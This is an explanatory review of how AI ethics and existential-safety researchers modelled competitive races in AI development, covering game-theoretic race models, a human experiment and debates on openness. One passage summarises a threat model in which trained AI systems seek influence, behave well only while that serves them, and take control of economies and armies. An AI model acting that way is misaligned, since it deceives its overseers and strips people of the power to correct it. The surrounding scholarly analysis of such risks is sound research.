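# Competitive pressure in AI development: how AI ethics and existential safety researchers modelled it in 2016–2020, and what happened afterwards

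## Two research communities and what each meant by competition

Competitive pressure in AI development is the push on a developer to act faster or more cheaply because a rival might otherwise gain. A company under that pressure may cut short its testing, spend less on safeguards, or accept a customer it would rather turn away. Between 2016 and 2020, two groups of researchers tried to work out how this pressure would affect the people who build AI. The groups mostly worked separately and had different companies, harms and time scales in mind.

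The AI ethics community studied fairness, accountability and corporate power, mainly in systems already in use, such as software that scores defendants or recognises faces. The existential safety community studied the risk that far more capable AI would cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. When ethics researchers wrote about competition, they usually pictured large technology firms selling products, deploying them on the public and fending off regulation. Existential safety researchers usually pictured a few developers racing to build one very powerful system. Claims about the face recognition market of 2018 could be checked against the market itself. There was no such check for claims about a race towards a machine that did not exist, which is probably one reason why existential safety researchers wrote models and scenarios while ethics researchers wrote case studies.

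### The AI ethics community

The main venue here was FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that began in 2018 and later became FAccT. Two New York institutes, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute at New York University, did much of the writing on companies. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now and formally launched it in November 2017. The MacArthur Foundation supported its 2017 report. In the announcement by the AI Now Institute (2017), Whittaker complained of "a tendency to focus on the distant future" in discussions of AI risk, while public institutions were already adopting systems with no agreed way to test them.

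A year later, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) described a highly concentrated industry whose internal governance mostly failed to hold anyone to account. Google had just issued ethical principles, and Microsoft, Facebook and others had assembled ethics boards or teams. Whittaker and colleagues doubted that much would follow, since nobody outside the companies could enforce any of it. Part of their explanation was that many of the incentives on such companies "penalize ethical action". Facebook's and Twitter's share prices, for example, had dropped sharply but briefly after the two companies announced efforts against misinformation and more spending on security and privacy.

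Two share-price falls are weak evidence for such a general claim. The passage also describes punishment by shareholders and mentions no rival. It offers no evidence that investors moved their money to a less scrupulous competitor. The pressure it describes comes from the profit motive in general, and competition is at most one source of that pressure.

### The existential safety community

The existential safety community grew up around the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford institute's director, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. OpenAI's early policy team also belonged to this community. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that prioritized risks from advanced AI, was a major funder and committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

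Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguished existential safety from ordinary safety. They considered the AI systems of 2020 too limited to threaten humanity's survival. In their view, a safety technique for self-driving cars might carry over to much more capable systems, or it might fail on them and create a false sense of security. They listed unsafe development races first among the social conditions that could lead to disaster. They also wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length.

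Both communities were small. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by topic, and estimated that AI safety made up 0.5% of the papers accepted in 2020, or about 35 papers. This count misses a good deal of existential safety research, because researchers often released their work as reports, preprints and blog posts. FAT* and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that also began in 2018, together published 138 papers in 2020, compared with 1,898 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. By 2025, safety had grown to 6.4% of papers at the ten conferences and overtaken ethics.

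### Where they overlapped, and how little they cited each other

AIES, an AI ethics conference created by two scientific societies, AAAI and ACM, was the obvious place for the two communities to meet. Its 2018 best-paper award went to the directors of CSER, which studies existential risk, and of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, for a paper warning about AI races and the rhetoric around them. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018), the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together the leading AI firms, sponsored the prize.

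Both communities included researchers who worked at technology companies. In 2018 Whittaker also had a post at Google and Crawford one at Microsoft Research. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all gave OpenAI as their affiliation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the existential safety community's main text on cooperation between companies. These researchers knew the industry from inside, but their employers had a stake in what they concluded about competition.

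The labels are loose, and some authors fit both. *AI safety* (2020), a bibliometric survey, even put AI ethics, fairness and privacy under "AI safety", along with technical problems like reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Critch and Krueger thought that fairness and accountability could become existential safety issues once AI systems had enough influence on the world.

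Evidence on cross-citation comes mostly from later years. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered all the FAccT and AIES papers since 2018 and a similar number from safety researchers, 3,555 in total up to July 2025, and had a language model check whether each one referred to the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never did. Most of the references that did exist were brief, and they classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Their method counts every AIES paper as ethics, even those by researchers from CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute, which are the most likely to mention existential risk. The share of papers from the ethics community itself that ignored the other field may therefore be well above 75%.

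Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked instead at who wrote papers together. In 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, which makes the divide look less absolute. Neither study isolates 2016–2020. For those years, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a coarser count in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*. They found that AI research as a whole had shifted from citing philosophy towards citing mathematics and computer science, but they did not separate the two communities. It is plausible that the two groups largely ignored each other at the time, but nobody seems to have measured it.

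### Attempts to join near-term and long-term concerns

Several people tried to close the gap. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", while admitting that this was a generalisation. His example of a presentist was Crawford, who had written in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum traced one strand of the futurist position to the moral premise that all lives count equally, which means future lives count too, and there could be a great many of them. He found this ironic, because the same premise lies behind the objection to racially biased software. He proposed instead distinguishing people who want AI to benefit society from people who pursue it for its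 intellectual interest. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together on professional norms, technical research and policy.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the seeming disconnect between the two sets of concerns was a mistake. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape long-term outcomes, and people working on today's problems could use the forecasting done by long-term researchers. Their thirteen references include both AI Now's 2016 report and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

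*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the distinction between near-term and long-term AI issues was harmful because people used it to conflate four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Neither label fits research on the very long-lasting effects of today's algorithms, for example. The paper's map of research places AI Now at present systems and immediate effects, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI at long-term effects from systems at every level of capability. Its survey of existing usage also found "race dynamics" given as an example of a long-term issue. AI Now was writing about the market incentives of 2018 at the time, but by convention part of the subject of competition already belonged to the community concerned with long-term issues.

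The last of these attempts, *Bridging the Gap* (2021) by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, borrowed a concept from legal theory, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

The invitations came mainly from institutes interested in existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later found a similar imbalance across their whole collection. Safety papers were more likely to connect the two fields' problems (2.14% against 1.19% of ethics papers), and ethics papers were more likely to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48% against 0.34%), though both were rare in either field.

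### Two pictures of competition

Existential safety researchers treated competition as a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose two developers each plan six months of testing. If one cuts that to three, it launches first and takes most of the customers. If both cut, they share the customers as before but with worse products. Whatever the other does, each does better by cutting, so both cut. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the same thing happens again at three months, and again at two, the developers are in a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its precautions in response to the others until all are worse off.

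How hard developers race depends on the prize. A first-mover advantage is the extra gain from being first to build or sell something, such as customers who never bother to switch. Bostrom considered a far larger prize, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 mathematical model, teams skimp on safety to be first to build a powerful AI. Askell and colleagues wrote about companies, and their argument relies on only a moderate first-mover advantage and doesn't require a point at which one company wins outright.

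Most of the harms that ethics researchers recorded were externalities, meaning that they fell on people outside the transaction. Someone whom a face recognition system wrongly matches to a suspect, for example, is not the vendor's customer and cannot respond by buying elsewhere, so more competition between vendors would not necessarily help that person. Ethics researchers also studied ethics owners, the employees responsible for ethics across a technology company. They warned of ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Their main tool for studying firms from outside was the algorithmic audit, a test of how a deployed system performs, often with separate results for each group of people.

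The two communities therefore proposed different remedies. Existential safety writers looked for ways rivals could trust each other enough to slow down. Whittaker and colleagues wanted regulators for each sector, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they distrusted any arrangement that left companies to police themselves. But the two fields have common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 163 papers that seriously engaged with the other field or tried to combine the two, and roughly one in seven of these discussed race incentives. The papers that did so largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

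### From GPT-2 to December 2026

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and, citing possible misuse, held back the full version until November. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which turned a contest among researchers into one for customers. Google and Microsoft announced chatbots within a day of each other in February 2023. GPT-4 followed in March, and in July Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies that train models near the current limit of capability became known as frontier developers. That September Anthropic published an early frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and other developers later published their own. Silva and Oduro point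 out that most such frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. OpenAI had reached its GPT-6 series by 2026, and developers were still competing in December of that year.

### How to test a text from 2016–2020

These events can be used to test what the two communities wrote, but much of the existential safety writing was conditional. Askell and colleagues analysed "more pessimistic scenarios" rather than making predictions, and they conceded that the advantage of moving first in AI might be weak or absent. Critch and Krueger likewise described what might happen and disclaimed any forecast. Judging such texts fairly requires checking whether their assumptions held before checking their conclusions. If a model assumes a large reward for coming first,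 developers' conduct counts for or against it only after someone has checked whether that reward existed.

Ethics researchers, by contrast, mostly described companies as they found them, so the reader has to add the forecast that the same incentives would govern the next product too.

Even careful reading can't establish how much competition changed companies' behaviour, because nobody can observe the same companies without it. If a developer shortened its safety tests in 2024, the reason may have been a rival's coming launch, the cost of testing, or a manager's sincere belief that the model was harmless. Some evidence can help narrow this down, such as a release date that moves just after a rival's announcement, internal messages that name the rival, testimony from staff who were present, and differences between companies under more and less pressure. But none of this is experimental evidence,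 and departing staff may have grievances that affect their testimony.

Each claim receives one of four verdicts. A claim *held* if its conditions came about, the predicted conduct followed, and direct evidence links that conduct to competition. It *held in part* if the conduct appeared only at some companies or only some of the time, or if the link to competition is inferred. It *failed* if the conditions came about but the predicted conduct did not follow. It is *not yet testable* if the conditions have not come about, or if people outside the companies cannot see enough to tell. For instance, no developer has gained a decisive strategic advantage, so claims about how a developer would behave when close to gaining one remain open.

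## How a race can lower safety: the mathematical models

The example of the two developers who cut their testing shows why a race can lower safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to show two things the example doesn't: where the cutting stops, and whether a third developer would make things worse. The paper came out first as a Future of Humanity Institute report and then, in 2016, in the journal *AI & Society*. Later modellers of AI races still refer to it.

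### One race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

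The size of μ reflects how much skill and resources count compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If μ is 2, the strongest possible team starts two points ahead of the weakest, which can't catch up just by dropping its precautions. If μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, and in equilibrium none of them takes any precautions.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

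Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. Suppose first that they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all face the same problem, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is es × ε/μ. Against that, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. The team stops cutting when gain and loss are equal:

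es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne)

If μ is at least ne, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

Adding a rival doesn't change what a team gains from a small cut in safety, but it reduces the loss the team expects from that cut. The team becomes less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose has little reason to care how safe its own system would have been.

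In the second case each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which happens with probability (x/μ) to the power n − 1. Balancing gain against loss as before gives

s(x) = x/(ne − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. Strong teams can afford precautions and weak ones can't. The danger comes when the whole field happens to be weak, because then the winner is weak too.

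In the third case, every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team will win, and its lead determines how much safety it can keep. If it leads the second team by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, so it holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses full safety if its lead is larger than e, and otherwise s = Δ/e, which falls toward zero as the lead narrows.

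The table gives the results for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(ne) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Their own capability | x/(ne − e + 1) | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 5/12 | 0.672 |

Two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk. Five teams choose s = 2/5, which gives a risk of 0.60. When capabilities are public, the risk depends on how close the race is. The average lead is two thirds of a point between two teams and one third of a point among five, so the leader of a bigger field has less room for safety precautions.

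Knowledge raises the risk because it lets teams adjust their precautions to their position. Ignorant teams all act as though they were average. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to do the same even if both are strong. In this example, information matters much less than the number of teams once the field is large. Going from two ignorant teams to five adds 60 percentage points of risk, while telling the five everything about each other adds only seven points more.

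Both rules have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability, 67% if every team's capability is public, and 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own.

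These figures depend heavily on the extreme assumption that e = 1, meaning that a company considers a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk with five ignorant teams from 0.60 to 0.20. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled another way to lower enmity, a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then hurts a developer less, which affects safety in the equations just as a lower e would. If the winner must donate half its profits, and the firms dislike the donations only a fifth as much as a disaster, an enmity of 1 acts like an enmity of 0.56. When capabilities are public, a team with a lead of 0.3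 would then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. However, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company rich enough to owe such a payment might also be powerful enough to avoid it.

The model also uses a single number, s, to represent everything a hurried team might neglect. Critch and Krueger, who cite it, described several ways for a race to go wrong. A hurried team might fail to notice how powerful its system is, or that the system's aims differ from its own. It might also have too little time to secure the system against theft or accidental release. If one of the competitors is an army, it might deploy its system deliberately, in a desperate attempt to overthrow the others. These failures call for different remedies, and a developer could guard against one while neglecting the rest.

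### Many rounds, and a chance of getting caught

In the first model, a team chooses its level of safety once and earns nothing until the race ends, whereas real companies can change course and sell products along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W rounds in which each developer chooses to be safe or unsafe in each round. Safety costs c per round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves v times as fast (v > 1). In every round the developers share a market income b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first also wins a prize B, far larger than b.

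An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is p for a developer that was always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that was unsafe only some of the time. In any given round, it may also be caught and lose that round's income.

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory instead of asking what a perfectly rational developer would do. This approach follows a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some members are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

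Take a short race first, in which the prize dwarfs everything earned on the way. Measure payoffs in units of B/W, the prize spread over the rounds. Two safe developers share the prize and get half a unit each. Two unsafe developers also share it, v times sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so each gets v(1 − p)/2. Both are therefore better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/v

That isn't enough to make safety spread. An unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth v(1 − p), and leaves the safe one with next to nothing. Add up what each type earns against both kinds of rival, and safety comes out ahead only if 1/2 is greater than 3v(1 − p)/2, or

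p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, everyone does better by taking risks and everyone takes them, so a rule that enforced safety would only slow development. Above 0.78, the risk of disaster is high enough that developers act safely without any rule. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but unsafe conduct takes over. In a short race, they found that regulation helps only in this zone. The zone grows as more developers join, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the safe ones.

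In a long race the prize is too distant to matter much, so the income from each round decides the outcome. Monitoring becomes important because developers who are caught lose that income. The dilemma also reverses, since developers can now earn more if they all take risks. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, which is more whenever p is below one half. The simulated population can still choose safety, partly because developers who copy their rivals make unsafe play less profitable. Han and colleagues concluded that less monitoring would raise welfare in such cases.

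The finding that regulation can do harm applies only to risks that developers bear themselves, because the model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the basic model a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk, and in the extended version it also hurts the other racers. Neither version counts harms to outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, although these were the ethics community's main concern. If such harms were counted, risk-taking would stop being the better collective outcome at a lower p, but the model can't show how much lower.

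In the original game, any developer may meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed developers on networks. A regular grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. On networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe play became much rarer and there was less need for regulation. They suggested that regulators could concentrate on the well-connected minority. This is encouraging for the AI industry as a whole, with its thousands of firms, but it probably doesn't apply well to the handful of companies at the frontier, which all compete with each other directly, more like the developers in the original game.

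Among the ethics community's own venues, FAT* may well have published almost no such models. None of the 43 works that Han and colleagues cite came from FAT*, but this is weak evidence because modellers mostly cite other modellers. Only a search of the FAT* proceedings would settle the matter. AIES did publish work on races. In 2019 it accepted a research agenda by Han, Pereira and Tom Lenaerts on modelling the "AI bidding war", a forerunner of the game described here. Its prize-winning 2018 paper was also about races, but mainly about the rhetoric around them.

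### Races without a finish line

Both models end when one competitor wins a prize and the others stop. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI development has such an end point. They thought it could be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of each other. They called the case for a definite end point speculative because it depends on AI progress being sudden or extremely fast.

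A perpetual race can still reduce safety if being ahead is worth something, several companies are close together and no leader has become entrenched. Companies might then cut back on safety until winning is barely worthwhile. But a perpetual race differs from a race with a single finish in two ways. A leader who is far enough ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, and Askell and colleagues cite economic work suggesting that perpetual races tend to end with one company dominant. Companies that compete repeatedly can also reward and punish each other, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single contest. Very rapid progress would remove this second advantage, because there might be no next round.

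So far the perpetual race is the better description. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 each changed who was ahead or how close the others were, but none ended the contest. Armstrong and colleagues' central claim, about teams racing for one decisive AI, can't yet be tested. Their equations don't apply directly to the actual race because they leave out everything a company earns or loses between one model and the next.

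Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a race with no finish line that leads to a gradual catastrophe. He thought this more likely than the usual picture, in which a powerful AI takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and less good at pursuing what people actually want, such as useful products or safe streets. As AI systems take over more decisions, the gap between the two widens. Corporations start to make their money by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces start to hide crimes instead of preventing them. People keep getting richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

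Competition matters less in this story than in the race models, but it is still important. Some states may slow down, and those that do "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This can happen without anyone cutting a safety test, because companies and countries adopt systems that perform well by the usual measures, and any company or country that holds back falls behind.

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes how training could also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems behave well while it serves them and stop when humans can no longer recover from a breakdown. Here too, no team wins the race, and society comes to depend on automation in general.

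The main objections came in the comments under *What failure looks like*. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 model, thought the slow middle stage was unstable. He argued that people would fix the problems if they had fairly trustworthy AI, and would soon lose everything else if they had lost the power to fix them. He also complained that the gentle wording led readers to overlook that AI systems would end up controlling the armies. Christiano agreed that he had understated the end state and that the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker. The researcher Wei Dai raised the problem of competition between countries. Some might forbid AI-run companies to merge, while others might allow mergers in order to gain an edge, until a single AI ran a whole economy and could take a decisive advantage after all. Christiano treated this as a way his scenario could get worse. He also wrote that his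 median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Critch and Krueger described a related danger a year later. Autonomous corporations might outcompete human institutions one industry at a time, from finance to mining, until they could sustain an economy without people and humans had nothing left to trade. No one would be responsible for the safety of this machine economy, because no one would have decided to deploy it as a whole. As with Christiano's scenario, the conditions have not come about and the claim remains open.

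*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race without a finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and public institutions, rises at a constant rate g, slower than full speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk doesn't fall as that firm moves further above the threshold.

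A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both stay level with the threshold, they grow at only g(α − β) but run no risk. Keeping pace with safety is therefore at least as good for both when the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is no lower than the growth they give up:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

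If racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the break-even hazard is 5% a year.

An outcome that is good for both firms isn't automatically stable. Fudenberg and Koh compared a strategy of always racing with one of restraint, in which the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium, and when it is high, only restraint is. In between, both are, so a firm will hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. This is more hopeful than the earlier example of the two developers, where each did better by cutting testing whatever the other did. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research nearly keeps up with full-speed development.

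The result depends on both firms knowing how large the risk is and seeing what the other is doing. If a firm can develop in private before its rival notices, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that breaks it can build a bigger lead. Real firms also disagree about the risk, and one that estimates it at 1% a year will race because it considers the risk low, which an agreement on strategy would not change.

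### What people did when they played the game

The modellers made assumptions about how developers respond to a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested these assumptions on 338 people recruited online. The participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played safe, that player earned 0.6 and the other 2.4. These are the round payoffs of the 2019 model with b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5 and no monitoring.

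The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. A winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

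Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and these failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played either. The size of the prize may explain part of the first result. Players face the maximum risk only if they play unsafe in every round. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize instead of sharing it, and that move carries only a 10% risk of ruin even in the most dangerous group.

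The finding in the title came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, in which players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. The statistical support is thin. The effect of position is just significant (p = 0.048) in the full regression, which accounts for a player's first move, but not when the first move is left out (p = 0.113). The effect is also specific to players who had just played safe, as had their rival. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimate is slightly reversed, with more unsafe play by those who were ahead.

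The evidence that people copy each other is better. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. That fits a race to the bottom, but it doesn't prove that the rival's move caused the response, since both players' choices depended on everything that had happened before. The experiment also can't show that people would have taken fewer risks without a rival, because every participant had one.

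The results may also not carry over to companies. The participants were members of the public playing for small stakes, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland, whereas a company's board has lawyers, customers and more time to think. Using language models as players instead doesn't solve this problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier models play the same game and a version for more than two companies, and their play was more extreme and less varied than people's.

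### Splitting the pressure into parts

Apart from wanting to beat a rival, a developer may hurry because it wants its profits sooner or ignores the harm that its speed does to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) separated these motives from competition itself. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any lab would destroy every lab's future profits.

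Suppose a lab is considering one more month of delay. If all the labs decided together, they would accept the month as soon as the reduction in hazard outweighed the cost of waiting for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A lab deciding alone needs a much larger reduction. With three labs, it counts only a third of the harm its speed causes, so the delay has to reduce the hazard three times as much, which adds 0.50 percentage points. The delay also lowers its odds of winning a commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The lab therefore accepts the month only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3%, 33 times the threshold for a joint decision.

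In the model, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same pace for all of them, chosen to maximize their joint profits, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Removing the contest closes 91% of that gap if it is done first, but only 39% if the labs have already been made to count the full harm of their own research. The order matters because the contest and the labs' neglect of the harm to others multiply each other's effects. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the neglect of harm to others accounts for the larger share.

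These percentages shouldn't be read as measurements. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that share. The contest therefore dominates partly because of how Gan set up the model. The remaining argument is by elimination. If labs race that fast despite that much danger, impatience and disregard for others can't explain it on their own, so something like a prize for being early must also contribute. If the danger is much smaller, or the labs believe it is, the argument is much weaker.

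Gan also used the model to test whether slowing down alone is pointless because rivals will press ahead. When one of the three labs slows to the jointly chosen pace, the other two slow down too, cutting their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. If the prize is smaller relative to the profits each lab would keep anyway, rivals can respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

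## What competitors know about each other: openness and secrecy

In the 2013 race model, the risk of disaster was usually higher when teams could see each other's capabilities. Real AI companies at the time showed each other a great deal. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, and OpenAI had put openness in its name. Some existential safety researchers worried that companies were sharing too much, while ethics researchers thought they were hiding too much, but the two groups were thinking of different information and different recipients.

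### How openness shrinks a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if AI developers released their code promptly and published their algorithms and ideas freely. He expected more developers to be able to build something close to the best system, because those with the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data.

A lead matters because it gives a developer time to work on safety. In Bostrom's example, a team has a working AI and needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. The team may be unable to do this work earlier because it depends on the details of the finished system. With a year's lead, the team can finish the work and still launch first, but with a one-month lead it would fall behind a competitor who may be less careful. A large lead also lets a developer use safety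 measures that make its system perform worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead, and then perhaps only until someone finds a more efficient method.

A crowded field is also more likely to contain someone reckless. Bostrom gave no figures, but for illustration, if each developer near the front has an independent one in ten chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

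All this shows only that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious. A leader that sees little danger may use its six months to get further ahead.

Bostrom was less worried that openness would speed up AI research as a whole. He thought that a single developer choosing to publish more would probably speed it up a little, but that a rule forcing everyone to publish might slow it down, because companies invest less in ideas they can't profit from.

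### What openness offers in return

Outsiders can help make a system safer only if they can examine it, and Bostrom suspected that safety work needs outside help more than other research does. A developer soon finds out if its system performs badly but may get no such feedback about a hidden danger, so it can fool itself more easily about safety than about performance. Openness about what AI can do and what developers expect next also gives governments and the public time to prepare.

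Another argument for openness was that it would prevent power from being concentrated. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people in AI safety disagreed about openness. She thought the fear of concentrated power was justified. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, but he doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Developers who share code may also share its flaws, and their systems could then all fail in the same way.

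Openness could also weaken the motive to race. Developers who expect a share of the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety, like teams with low enmity in the race model. But Bostrom noted that this reassurance is lost if developers are expected to publish freely now and stop once AI becomes powerful, which is the obvious way to enjoy openness without its dangers. Their rivals then can't count on a share later.

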